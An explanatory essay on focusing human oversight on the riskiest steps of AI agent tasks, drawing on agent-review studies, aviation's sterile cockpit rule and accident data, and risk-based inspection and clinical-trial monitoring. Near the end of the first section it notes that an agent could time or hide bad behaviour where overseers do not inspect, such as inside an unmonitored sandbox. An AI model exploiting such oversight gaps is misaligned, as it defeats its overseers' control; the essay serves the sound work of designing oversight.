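# Concentrating human oversight on the high-risk steps of AI agent tasks

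## What does it mean to concentrate oversight on risky steps?

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line, a browser or a payment service. Each time the agent uses a tool, for example to run a command, change a file or send a message, it takes an action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which it gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and starts again. Depending on its length, a task may take anywhere from a handful of loops to several hundred.

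Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that an error in a conversation often remains only text, while the same error in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or send money to the wrong place. This is why it is widely agreed that agents need human oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use "human oversight" to cover all the ways people watch an automated system, check its work, step in or overrule it.

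People have limited attention, though, so Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as a scarce resource to be used where it matters most. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic of how its customers use agents, found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. According to Anthropic, one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

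Concentrating oversight means reviewing an agent's high-risk steps instead of every step. People decide in advance which kinds of action, or which phases of a task, are likely to cause serious harm if they go wrong. Each of these steps has a gate, a point where the agent must stop until a person or an automated reviewer lets it continue. Between gates, the agent works without asking for approval. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independently an agent operates regardless of its abilities, so the same agent can do the same job under quite different oversight arrangements.

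### One task, 200 actions

Suppose a small online shop's checkout page applies some discounts twice. The owner asks an agent to fix the bug, test the fix, correct the affected orders in the database, put the repaired page live, and pay the invoice from the software supplier that traced the bug. The job takes 200 actions.

| Step | Actions | What could go wrong | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug in a working copy of the code | 120 | The fix is wrong | No |
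| Run tests on a separate machine | 74 | A test passes that should fail | No |
| Rewrite the totals of past orders in the live database | 3 | The shop loses or corrupts its records | Yes |
| Deploy the new version to the live site | 2 | Customers cannot pay, or pay the wrong sum | Yes |
| Pay the supplier | 1 | The money goes to the wrong account | Yes |

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists almost the same actions as examples of irreversible ones: emailing third parties, making financial transactions, modifying production databases (the ones a live service runs on) and deploying code to live systems.

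### Four grounds for marking a step

Choosing steps by probability of error alone would concentrate oversight on the wrong ones. The agent is most likely to make a mistake while writing the fix, because that is the hard part, but a bad edit to a working copy takes only a few minutes to correct. Suppose one edit in ten is wrong and costs $5 of rework, while one database change in five hundred is wrong and costs $50,000. The expected loss (probability multiplied by size of loss) is 50 cents for the edit and $100 for the database change, although the edit is fifty times as likely to be wrong.

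Size of loss is therefore a separate ground, and the form of an action is a poor guide to it. Chen and colleagues observe that a typed command usually gives more direct control over files and networks than a mouse click does, yet a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. Risk also depends on settings. The 74 test actions in the table are low-risk only if the test machine has no link to the live database. If someone has left the live database's password in a configuration file, a routine test that empties its tables before starting will delete the shop's live data.

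A step can also be risky because it is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effects with acceptable effort or expense. This depends on circumstances as much as on the action. The database change can be undone if the owner has a working backup, but may be permanent otherwise. Unlike the size of a loss, irreversibility affects when review needs to happen. A person can review a reversible step the next morning and correct it. For irreversible actions whose remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights would be unacceptable, *AI Agents Under EU Law* says that review after the fact is not enough and calls for real-time intervention, including confirmation before high-impact actions.

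Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify 998,481 actions from late 2025 and early 2026, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. But Anthropic could examine the actions only one at a time, so the figure would not include a series of harmless-looking steps that together had an irreversible effect.

The remaining ground for treating a step as risky is its effect on people outside the task. The shop's owner chose to use an agent and accepted some risk, but the customers and the supplier did not, and they may have no way to notice an error or stop it. This effect doesn't depend on whether the step can be undone. A ten-minute checkout failure is reversible but affects customers, whereas deleting the owner's only copy of some private notes is permanent but harms nobody else. The payment meets three of the four grounds because it can be large, it is hard to recall, and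 somebody else is waiting for the money.

### The same task under four designs

In the strictest design, the agent sends the owner a permission prompt before every action, asking them to approve or refuse it. At fifteen seconds each, the 200 prompts take 50 minutes to answer, and the agent sits idle whenever the owner is away. The owner sees every dangerous command, but 194 of the prompts concern routine work, and people pay less attention to each prompt after answering many harmless ones, a decline known as approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of the prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that an operator who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

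Some users go further and switch off the approval prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had let Codex, the company's coding agent, run any command beginning with "python" without asking. Such commands can do nearly anything, so even when a system is designed to have people check every action, they can end up checking very little of what the agent does.

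If the owner approves only the high-risk steps, the prompts fall from 200 to six, and the owner can spend five minutes on each and finish in half an hour. That is enough time to confirm a backup exists, read the change about to go live, or compare the bank details on the invoice with those on the last one. Mitchell and colleagues call this approach action gating, and suggest that the gate might offer several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject.

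This design could miss anything that goes wrong in the other 194 actions. The agent would run the test that empties the live database without asking the owner first. More subtly, the agent could misread the discount rule and then write a test containing the same mistake. At the deployment gate, the owner would see that the tests had passed and approve. Chen and colleagues distinguish the point where a failure becomes visible from the point where its cause entered, and here the cause entered perhaps a hundred actions before the owner's review.

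Continuous monitoring means watching the whole task as it runs, with the power to interrupt at any moment. If the agent works for three hours, the owner watches for three hours. An owner who has followed the task from the start might catch the misread discount rule when the agent first writes it down. But people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement), and agents generate intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that oversight gets even harder when several agents interact, and that its cost can undermine the reason for delegating the work.

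In the last design, an automated reviewer, which is a separate model or program, checks the agent's actions and can block them or refer them to a person. Claude Code's auto mode works roughly this way. A classifier checks each action, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user. In OpenAI's Codex, the reviewer examines only requests to act outside a sandbox, a confined area where the agent can freely read files, edit a specified folder and run local commands.

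Trębacz and colleagues give figures for a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to wait for a person after the other three. At those rates, a 200-action job would send about 14 actions to the reviewer, and only about one job in 17 would stop to wait for a person. The shop's job would probably interrupt its owner more often, since it ends in a run of consequential actions.

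So the design requires very little human effort. It does use more computing and add some delay, and the reviewer makes errors. On artificial test cases of prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes, OpenAI's reviewer refused 99.3%. On cases where the agent was overeager, including unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, it refused 90.3%, missing about one in ten. It also allows risky actions that the user has explicitly requested. The shop's owner did request a payment, so a well-made forged invoice might pass. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with an automated reviewer in place.

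This design also concentrates human attention, but the reviewer decides case by case what to refer while the task runs, whereas the owner's six gates come from a list drawn up before it began.

### Before the harm or after it

A gate holds an action until someone has judged it, so a refusal prevents the harm. Monitoring does not guarantee this, because the action may finish before anyone can stop it. For example, a command that overwrites the totals of past orders may take less than a second, and a person watching would then notice the error only after the damage was done. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* uses the phrase "notification rather than control" for cases where an agent asks only after it has committed an irreversible action.

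Gates can also miss faults, because the person judges a proposal and some faults appear only in use. The repaired checkout may look fine at the gate and then fail when a thousand customers arrive at once. Somebody watching the error rate after deployment can restore the old version before most of the loss has built up. Monitoring suits harm that builds up gradually and that people can stop partway, but only a check beforehand can prevent harm that happens all at once.

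When people concentrate on the risky steps, the other 194 actions can still be checked. The shop can log every edit, block the test machine from reaching live data, and have an automated reviewer check the commands. Chen and colleagues propose matching oversight to risk, with logging and later verification for low-risk navigation and a preview, confirmation or explicit approval for high-impact actions. Mitchell and colleagues would add automated checks of properties that need no judgement, and batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. The owner could then read the result of 120 coding actions as one document.

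*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes two ways to bring in a person besides a preset list: the agent can ask when it is uncertain, and the program coordinating the agents can call for review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. The software practitioners studied in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) set limits in advance, follow the work as it happens or review the result afterwards, depending on risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure.

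### What the proposal needs

Some arithmetic shows what the proposal depends on. Let *h* be the share of all expected harm that a good check at the marked steps could stop. Let *d* be the fraction of that harm which a person does stop when asked only there, and *r* the fraction of the remaining harm that other checks stop. The share of harm prevented is then

*h* × *d* + (1 − *h*) × *r*.

A person who approves every action gives less attention to each one and stops a fraction *d*₀ of all harm. Without the other checks (*r* = 0), concentrating oversight stops more harm than this only if *d* / *d*₀ is greater than 1 / *h*. If the marked steps account for half the harm, the person must stop more than twice as large a fraction of the harm at those steps as they would stop overall when approving every action.

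Harm must therefore cluster at steps that people can identify beforehand, meaning *h* must be large. The rarity of irreversible actions is encouraging, but harm can also start at other steps, as it did when the discount rule was misread during ordinary edits. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that because agents are flexible by design, nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures in advance. An incomplete list could still cover most of the harm, but only evidence about real failures can show whether it would.

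When the gate stops the agent, the approver must also judge the step well, and having enough time does not guarantee that. The approver has to assess the decision as an expert in the task would, anticipate side effects, and keep track of the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions. An owner who cannot read database commands gains little from spending five minutes on one. The approval prompt also has to show the right level of detail, because someone who approves only a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a single command.

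The arithmetic also assumes that *d* is constant, which may not be true. Mitchell and colleagues revive what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the more its operator's skill and awareness decay, until the operator is least prepared when needed. An owner who skips reviewing 194 routine actions saves attention but also loses practice at reviewing.

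Finally, the steps that humans don't review need some other safeguard, partly because accidents can happen there. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could choose plans, explanations or timing that hide bad behaviour. A fixed list of reviewed steps makes this prediction easy. An automated reviewer placed only at the edge of a sandbox leaves the same gap. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions might act inside the sandbox, which their reviewer doesn't check, and they call for additional monitoring, including of the reasoning the agent writes out as it works.

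## How does aviation treat its most dangerous phases?

In 1981, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted what pilots call the sterile cockpit rule for the dangerous parts of a flight. During taxi, takeoff, landing and most other flying below 10,000 feet, an airline crew may do only what safe flight requires. The rule looks like a precedent for concentrating oversight on an agent's high-risk steps. However, pilots also keep watching the aircraft for the rest of the flight, whereas the shop owner who approves six actions out of 200 sees nothing between approvals.

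### Eastern 212

The rule followed several accidents in which crews had let their attention drift. One was the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 212 on its approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, on September 11, 1974. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., Charlotte, North Carolina* (1975), the two pilots chatted about unrelated subjects for much of the descent. They then noticed an amusement-park tower and made 12 remarks about it in 35 seconds. During that time the aircraft descended through 1,800 feet, although it should have held that altitude until it passed a checkpoint that was still 1.5 nautical miles ahead.

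While the crew were talking, an alarm sounded because the ground was only 1,000 feet below, and they silenced it. Testimony at the Board's hearing suggested that many pilots considered this alarm a nuisance, much as users come to see permission prompts. The aircraft came down 3.3 miles short of the runway, and 72 of the 82 people on board died.

The talk about the tower stopped about 70 seconds before impact. The descent slowed at that point, so the first officer, who was flying, had probably looked back at his instruments. He still didn't realise how low he was. The captain had given the checkpoint altitude as 1,800 feet above sea level, but the main altimeters showed height above the airport. The Board speculates that the first officer may have read 670 feet as 1,670 and thought he was only slightly low. If so, he was looking at the right instrument in time to act, but missed the danger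 because he had lost track of the situation a minute earlier. An owner who looks at an agent's work only when it stops at a gate could make the same kind of mistake.

### What the rule forbids

The US federal regulation *Flight crewmember duties* (eCFR, 1981) prohibits pilots from performing any duties during a critical phase of flight "except those duties required for the ...". The critical phases are "all ground operations involving taxi, takeoff and landing", plus all other flying below 10,000 feet "except cruise flight". During these phases, the regulation prohibits meals, idle conversation, unrelated reading, payroll forms and announcements about the scenery. The captain must also stop anything else that could distract the crew.

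The regulation limits what pilots may do besides flying during certain phases, but they must still watch the aircraft at other times. For the shop owner, an equivalent rule would forbid answering email while reviewing a deployment, and the owner would still have to follow the other 194 actions. The FAA also restricts some distractions outside those phases. In 2014 it banned the use of personal phones and laptops at the controls throughout the flight, including cruise, with exceptions for purposes such as operating the aircraft or handling an emergency.

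The FAA's *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers* (1981) explains why the agency narrowed its draft restrictions on crew activities. The draft had covered every part of a flight except cruise. Some commenters objected that short flights have hardly any cruise, so the FAA allowed crews to talk during climb and descent above 10,000 feet. It gave as a further reason that conversation can help keep pilots alert.

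The FAA's evidence for the rule was suggestive but not strong. Besides Eastern 212, the FAA cited a 1978 collision near San Diego, although investigators had concluded that the crew's conversation "was not causal". It also reviewed 475 reports of cockpit distraction from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which pilots report their own incidents. Its published count sorts these reports under headings such as altitude alerts, equipment faults and checklists. The FAA also looked at reports about paperwork and idle talk, the distractions the rule bans, but gave no count for them.

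It is also unclear how much the rule has helped. ASRS Directline's *Issue Number 4*, a safety bulletin, credits it with reducing hazards from cockpit distraction but gives no figures. In the same issue, Sumwalt's *The Sterile Cockpit* (1993) reviews 63 incident reports that involved the rule. Nearly half described an aircraft straying from its proper altitude, and the most common breach was idle conversation. Sumwalt thought most breaches were unintentional and noted that accidents of this kind had continued after 1981. The review shows that crews break the rule, but it can't show how many accidents the rule prevented. None of these sources compares accident rates before and after 1981, and such a comparison would be hard to interpret because aircraft, training and warning systems were also changing.

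A fixed boundary also creates problems. One commuter pilot in Sumwalt's review regularly cruised at 8,000 feet, and the rule exempts cruise. The crew got used to chatting along the route and strayed from their altitude. The pilot suggested that crews on such flights stop chatting at a set distance from the airport instead.

The sterile cockpit rule can also keep useful information from pilots. In July 1995, a flight attendant on a small airliner heard a door leaking just after takeoff. The door came off at 600 feet. She later said she hadn't thought of calling the pilots, because the cockpit was sterile.

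### Where fatal accidents happen

The case for treating some phases of flight differently rests on accident counts. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers 31 fatal accidents to large commercial jets from 2016 to 2025, with 1,115 deaths on board. Boeing also estimates the share of a 1.5-hour flight spent in each phase. The last column of the table divides each phase's number of accidents by its share of flight time.

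| Phase | Share of flight time | Fatal accidents | Deaths on board | Fatal accidents per 1% of flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, loading, parked or under tow | Not included | 2 | 0 | n/a |
| Takeoff | 1% | 5 | 177 | 5 |
| Initial climb | 1% | 2 | 17 | 2 |
| Later climb, flaps up | 14% | 3 | 347 | 0.21 |
| Cruise | 57% | 3 | 68 | 0.05 |
| Descent | 11% | 1 | 71 | 0.09 |
| Initial approach | 12% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
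| Final approach | 3% | 4 | 165 | 1.3 |
| Landing | 1% | 11 | 270 | 11 |

Takeoff, initial climb, final approach and landing together take 6% of the flight, about five and a half minutes. They hold 22 of the 31 fatal accidents, or 71%. Seven more happened during the other 94% of flight time, and two happened on the ground. Leaving out those two, the accident rate per minute in the four short phases, compared with the rate in the rest of the flight, is

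(22 ÷ 6) ÷ (7 ÷ 94) ≈ 49.

So a minute in one of these phases is about 49 times as likely to contain a fatal accident as a minute elsewhere in the flight. This figure is rough because the time shares are rounded to whole percentages, and it may be too low because real flights tend to be longer than 1.5 hours. Boeing counted 78.3 million flight-hours and 33.1 million departures in 2025, an average of about 142 minutes per flight. If the extra time is all cruise, the ratio rises to about 80.

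Airbus' *Accidents by Flight Phase* also reports that most accidents from 2005 to 2025 happened during takeoff, approach or landing. It attributes the danger of approach and landing to high workload combined with a greater chance of unexpected events. The crew has to navigate, reconfigure the aircraft and talk to controllers, often in crowded airspace or bad weather.

### What the accident counts leave out

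Deaths are less concentrated than accidents. The same four phases account for 629 of the 1,115 deaths on board, or 56%, and the ratio per minute falls from 49 for accidents to about 20 for deaths. Accidents in the rest of the flight were rarer but killed an average of 69 people each, compared with 29 in the four short phases.

The later climb accounts for 31% of the deaths, nearly all from two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Lion Air 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in 2019. Watching closely only during the four short phases would have left out the part of the flight with the most deaths. The sterile cockpit rule also covers climbs and descents below 10,000 feet, but it therefore restricts a longer stretch of each flight.

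Earlier, *h* stood for the share of expected harm that a good check at the marked steps could stop. If checks in a phase could stop only the accidents that happen in that phase, *h* for the four short phases would be about 0.71 measured in accidents and 0.56 measured in deaths. With no other safeguards, a crew that watched only during those phases could prevent as many deaths as a crew watching throughout only if the fraction of deaths it stopped in those phases was 1.8 times the fraction the other crew stopped overall. That is a demanding target, even though the dangerous phases of flight are unusually well known.

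The 71% share also comes from only 31 accidents, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 53% to 84%. Even 53% is far more than the 6% of flight time these phases take, so accidents do concentrate in them, but exactly how much is uncertain.

The death figures are even less stable, because a single crash can change them a lot. Boeing's summary excludes Air India 171, which crashed seconds after takeoff in June 2025 and killed 241 people on board, because the accident was still officially categorized as "unknown or undetermined" when the summary came out. Including it would raise the four phases' share of deaths from 56% to 64%.

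EgyptAir 804, which crashed in 2016, has the opposite effect. Its official category was also "unknown" until it was recently reclassified as a fire. Boeing now counts it under cruise, where it accounts for 66 of the decade's 68 cruise deaths. Before the change, the same table would have shown only two deaths in cruise, which takes up more than half of flight time.

Another reason for caution in applying Boeing's figures to agents is that they exclude sabotage, hijacking and military action, so they show where accidents happen, not where an attacker would strike. An agent that reads untrusted web pages or email also faces attackers, who can choose when to strike.

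Also, pilots, autopilots and air traffic controllers monitored all of these flights throughout. Cruise is probably safer in itself, since a pilot at 35,000 feet has time to recover from a mistake that would be fatal at 200 feet. But some of its good record may be due to the monitoring. The figures only cover cruise with people watching, so we can't use them to work out how much harm there would be if people stopped.

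### What a quiet phase can hide

The EgyptAir fire could have happened without any planned change of speed, height or direction. A list of the crew's most dangerous actions would not have helped anyone spot it, because a fire isn't something the crew does. Gates have the same limitation because they respond only to the agent's own actions. If the shop's database fails during routine coding, no gate will alert the owner until the agent tries to do something on the list.

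Less serious surprises in cruise are fairly common. Of the 36 accidents Boeing lists for 2025, six happened in cruise, and none of these was fatal. One aircraft strayed from its altitude after the autopilot disconnected. Two others happened when aircraft responded to collision warnings, with a serious injury in each. Another aircraft hit an object in mid-air.

Cruise still has by far the lowest fatal accident rate per minute of any phase except initial approach, which had no fatal accidents. It therefore makes sense for pilots to give cruise less attention than landing. The important questions are how much less attention it needs and what pilots should still check.

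### Checking that rises and falls

The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) gives the most detailed answer. A working group of airlines, pilots' unions, manufacturers and US government agencies wrote it to help crews notice when an aircraft departs from its intended path. The guide divides a flight into areas of low, medium and high vulnerability. An area is more vulnerable if a deviation there is more likely or would have worse consequences.

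For each level, the guide recommends how often pilots should check the instruments and what other work they may do. One pilot flies and the other is the "pilot monitoring", though both must watch the flight path.

| Vulnerability | Examples | How often to check | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Taxiing near a runway, starting a turn, the last 1,000 feet before levelling off, final approach | As often as when flying by hand through a major change of path or speed | Avoid if possible; the pilot monitoring does anything that can't wait |
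| Medium | Most climbs and descents, other taxiing | As often as when flying by hand towards a change that is about to happen | Short, essential tasks, usually by the pilot monitoring |
| Low | Steady cruise, standing on a taxiway with the brakes set | As often as when flying by hand, straight and level | Either pilot, but not both at once |

Even the lowest level involves regular checking. At least one pilot must stay focused on the flight path, and the crew must check often enough to catch a deviation before it becomes unmanageable. The guide gives no number of checks per minute. According to the guide, no objective scale exists, so pilots have to judge the rate by comparing it with flying by hand.

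This approach falls between approving only the listed steps and watching every step equally. High-risk steps get close attention, and the rest of the task gets less, but always some. Spot checks on an agent's unlisted actions would follow the same principle.

The guide also tells crews to use quiet periods to prepare for busy ones. Pilots should discuss the approach before they begin to descend, study charts during cruise, and postpone nonurgent tasks until after a high-vulnerability area. While an agent is still writing code, its reviewer could likewise read the deployment plan and confirm that a backup exists. The reviewer would then reach the gate already knowing what the change was supposed to do, which would help prevent the loss of context that may have contributed to the Eastern 212 crash.

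Pilots can sometimes create a quiet period when they need one. On the ground, a crew with a distracting job to do can stop the aircraft and set the parking brake, which turns a vulnerable area into a safe one. Unlike an aircraft in the air, an agent can stop and wait at any point in most tasks.

### How well crews actually watch

The Flight Safety Foundation recommends the vulnerability scheme, which airlines may adopt, change or reject, but reports no trial of it. It does report several kinds of evidence about how pilots monitor in practice.

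The largest body of data comes from observers who sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and rate the crew. Over about ten years, they made more than 15,000 observations across 70 projects. They rated monitoring as "poor" or "marginal" for 20% of crews before takeoff, 21% during takeoff and climb, and 24% during descent, approach and landing. Crews therefore monitored no better during descent, approach and landing, the phase with the most fatal accidents, and may have done slightly worse. That phase is also harder, so the lower rating may reflect its difficulty more than a lack of effort. The observers gave no separate rating for cruise, so the data can't show how much attention drops when little is happening.

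Crews that checked less carefully before takeoff also tended to mismanage more errors. Crews rated "poor" during preflight and taxi averaged 2.1 mismanaged errors per flight, compared with 0.7 for crews rated "good" or "outstanding". The aircraft entered an undesired state, meaning one that could have become unsafe, on 66% of flights with "poor" crews and about 35% of flights with "good" ones.

This correlation could mean that careful habits in one phase carry over to others. But as the guide points out, fatigue or overload could cause both the weak monitoring and the errors. The same observers recorded the errors and rated the crews, so seeing a crew make mistakes may have lowered its rating.

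A simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, which the Flight Safety Foundation summarises, measured attention more directly by tracking experienced pilots' eyes during critical phases of flight. Modern autopilots have many modes, and a small display shows which one is active. Pilots failed to check this display after about a third of mode changes. When the researchers made it show a wrong mode during climb, a third of the pilots never looked straight at it, and none reported the error, although they had been told to report anything unusual.

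Most of the pilots, then, looked at the false display and still missed the problem. When the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed in the same study, 30% of the pilots noticed only late in the approach, and another 30% never noticed. These pilots were trained and were paying attention at a time they knew to be dangerous. So *d* in the earlier arithmetic, the fraction of harm that a person stops at the marked steps, can be well below 1 even under good conditions.

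The guide also draws on 188 incident reports from pilots at a large US airline. Each report involved at least one monitoring error, and the working group counted 193 errors in all.

| Phase | Monitoring errors |
|---|---|
| Preflight and pushback | 6 |
| Taxi out | 30 |
| Takeoff | 4 |
| Climb | 36 |
| Cruise | 16 |
| Descent | 52 |
| Approach | 33 |
| Landing | 4 |
| Taxi in | 12 |

Descent has the most monitoring errors by far but only one of Boeing's 31 fatal accidents. Landing has four of the errors and 11 of the fatal accidents. One explanation is that there is usually enough height and time to correct an error during descent, but very little of either during landing. The error counts come from voluntary reports, so they exclude errors that nobody noticed.

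The pilot monitoring caught the errors in a third of the incidents, and air traffic control caught them in another third. Controllers follow the aircraft from the ground, with their own instruments and without the distractions of the cockpit, so they can catch mistakes that both pilots missed. An automated reviewer or a second person could do the same for an agent, provided they don't rely on the same information as the agent or its owner.

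Monitoring is hard in busy and quiet phases for different reasons. During an approach, according to the guide, pilots have to fit monitoring in among many other tasks, and they can neglect it when something else takes their attention. During cruise, they watch for rare faults in very reliable machinery, and their vigilance declines however hard they try. The sterile cockpit rule helps with the first problem by removing some of the competing tasks, but it does little about the second because most of its restrictions don't apply in cruise.

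### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Every airline flight takes off, climbs, descends and lands. Because there are more than 33 million departures a year, Boeing can measure how often each phase goes wrong, though a single crash can still shift the results by several percentage points. Agent tasks vary far more. One job may end with a deployment, another may have two payments in the middle, and a third may have no obvious dangerous step. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list an agent's possible action sequences in advance, whereas airline crews know the sequence before they board.

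Flight phases are also easy to recognise. An altimeter shows when an aircraft has gone below 10,000 feet, and that boundary means much the same on most flights, although Sumwalt reported a warning that it may be too low at high-altitude airports. The same agent command can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, as with the shop's test that empties tables. To mark that step correctly, someone has to know how the system is set up, and the setup can change between runs.

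Danger and workload tend to coincide in the cockpit. The FAA described critical phases as those in which the crew is busiest, so removing other duties gives pilots more capacity when they need it. An AI agent's most dangerous step, however, may be a single short command after hours of complicated but harmless work. The person approving that command has plenty of time but may not understand it, and a rule against distraction won't help them understand it.

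Some agent work does resemble a scheduled flight. A company that uses an agent to process 10,000 similar invoices a month repeats the same sequence, with a recognisable payment step, often enough to see where errors occur. It could build its own version of Boeing's table within a year, as long as it also recorded what went wrong between the payments. A developer who gives an agent a different problem every day has no such record.

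## How does risk-based inspection choose where to look, and does it work?

A refinery has thousands of pipes, tanks and valves, and most of them never fail, so its engineers have to estimate where a leak or rupture is likely instead of counting accidents as Boeing does. Many plants use risk-based inspection, which allocates inspections by the estimated probability and consequence of failure instead of equally or on a fixed schedule. The American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body, publishes two widely used guides to the method. API 580 describes what an inspection programme should include, and API 581 gives formulas. Someone who lists the high-risk steps for an AI agent is making the same kind of estimate, usually with less evidence.

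### From types of damage to inspection dates

The engineers first list the ways each part can degrade. A pipe might corrode from the inside, crack under repeated heating, or rust beneath its insulation. The list determines where inspectors look and which tools they bring, since a gauge that measures wall thickness can miss a fine crack. If the engineers leave out a type of damage, nobody estimates its probability or checks for it.

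They then estimate the probability that the part will fail. API 581 begins with a generic failure rate for that type of equipment and adjusts it:

probability of failure = generic failure rate × damage factor × management factor.

The damage factor rises with expected wear and falls when thorough inspections have found the part sound. The management factor reflects how well the company runs the plant.

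To estimate the consequence of a failure, the engineers work out how much material would escape, whether it could ignite, who is nearby and how long the plant would stay shut. They can express the consequence as money or as the size of the area affected. They then multiply it by the probability of failure to get each part's risk, and rank the parts by risk.

Because damage builds up, the risk from a part normally grows each year. API 581 schedules the next inspection before the risk reaches a limit set by the plant's operator. After the inspection, engineers replace their assumptions about wear with the inspectors' measurements and calculate a new date. Inspection shows how bad the damage is but doesn't slow corrosion, so the danger falls only when somebody repairs or replaces the part or changes how the plant uses it.

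### Three parts of a plant

Suppose a plant can afford 12 inspections over the next 12 years for three pieces of equipment. The table uses invented numbers.

| Equipment | Chance of failure per year | Cost of a failure | Expected loss per year | Inspections by calendar | Inspections by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-water line | 1 in 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 4 | 1 |
| Crude-oil pipe | 1 in 100 | $3 million | $30,000 | 4 | 9 |
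| Gas storage sphere | 1 in 5,000 | $40 million | $8,000 | 4 | 2 |

Under the calendar schedule, each part is inspected every three years. In the last column, inspections are divided roughly in proportion to expected loss, which is simpler than API 581's timing rule. The water line breaks far more often than the other two parts, but it is cheap to fix, so it drops to a single inspection. The crude-oil pipe is inspected about every 16 months.

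Suppose rainwater has got under the sphere's insulation, and the sphere's real chance of failure is 1 in 500. Its expected loss is then $80,000 a year, or 71% of the total for all three parts, so it should get about nine of the 12 inspections. The plan gives it two. Even a much smaller error would change the ranking, because the sphere should rank first once its real chance of failure is about four times the estimate.

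The plant's history probably wouldn't reveal the mistake. A company that ran ten such spheres for 20 years would have a 96% chance of seeing no failures if the estimate of 1 in 5,000 were right, and a 67% chance if the true figure were 1 in 500.

Updating the estimates after each inspection should eventually correct the error, but this takes longest for the lowest-ranked parts because inspectors seldom visit them. If the engineers had overestimated the danger from the crude-oil pipe, they could find out within about 16 months. The sphere's first inspection might be six years away, and it would help only if the inspectors looked beneath the insulation. Some plant accidents have started at places nobody had inspected.

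### Less checking, about as many faults

People claim that targeting saves effort, finds more problems per check, and reduces harm. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. If a plant halves its inspections and has no more leaks than before, it has saved effort, but the earlier inspections may never have prevented many leaks.

These claims are hard to test in refineries because serious failures are rare. Clinical trials provide better evidence. A large trial may run at a hundred hospitals or clinics, and its organisers send monitors to check that patients were eligible and gave proper consent, and that the reported data match the medical records. Many trials have aimed to check every figure for every patient.

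In the ADAMON study, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to either extensive monitoring or lighter, risk-adapted monitoring (*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, 2017). At the extensively monitored sites, monitors checked all the data for all patients.

The risk-adapted plan was more selective. In trials of intermediate risk, monitors checked every patient's consent but only a sample of patients for other key data. The sample was at least 20% of patients at sites without noticeable problems and at least 50% at sites with them. Sites with problems also got at least three visits a year instead of one. In low-risk trials, each site got a single visit.

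Auditors who didn't know which kind of monitoring a site had received then examined the files of 1,618 patients. They found at least one major violation of the trial's rules or of good practice for 64% of patients under extensive monitoring and 59% under risk-adapted monitoring. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues found practically no difference. They calculated that extensive monitoring could lower the share of patients with a major violation by 8.2 percentage points at most. Extensive monitoring took 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as much time on site as risk-adapted monitoring.

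A French study called OPTIMON set out to make a similar comparison. Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 review of eight studies, combines two large studies of risk-based monitoring. Patients under risk-based monitoring were 1.03 times as likely to have a major or critical problem (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). The review concludes with moderate certainty that the risk-based approach is no worse. It also found that extensive monitoring cost up to 3.4 times as much, though the evidence on cost is weaker.

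So targeting can save effort, at least in trials of low or intermediate risk. ADAMON excluded high-risk trials, where the risk-adapted plan would have required nearly as much monitoring as the extensive one.

The benefit of either kind of monitoring is less clear. Despite the monitoring, 62% of the audited patients had a major violation. Brosteanu and colleagues found no sign that either approach prevented violations, and sites didn't consistently do better with later patients. Monitoring did help correct existing problems. Of the 432 consent problems that monitors found, the auditors no longer reported 298 (69%).

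Extensive monitoring may also have caught some omissions that risk-adapted monitoring missed. Sites failed to report 290 serious adverse events, such as hospital admissions, on time. Sites under extensive monitoring never reported 18% of theirs, compared with 31% for sites under risk-adapted monitoring. Even a late report is much better than none, because it helps the organisers find out whether a treatment is hurting people.

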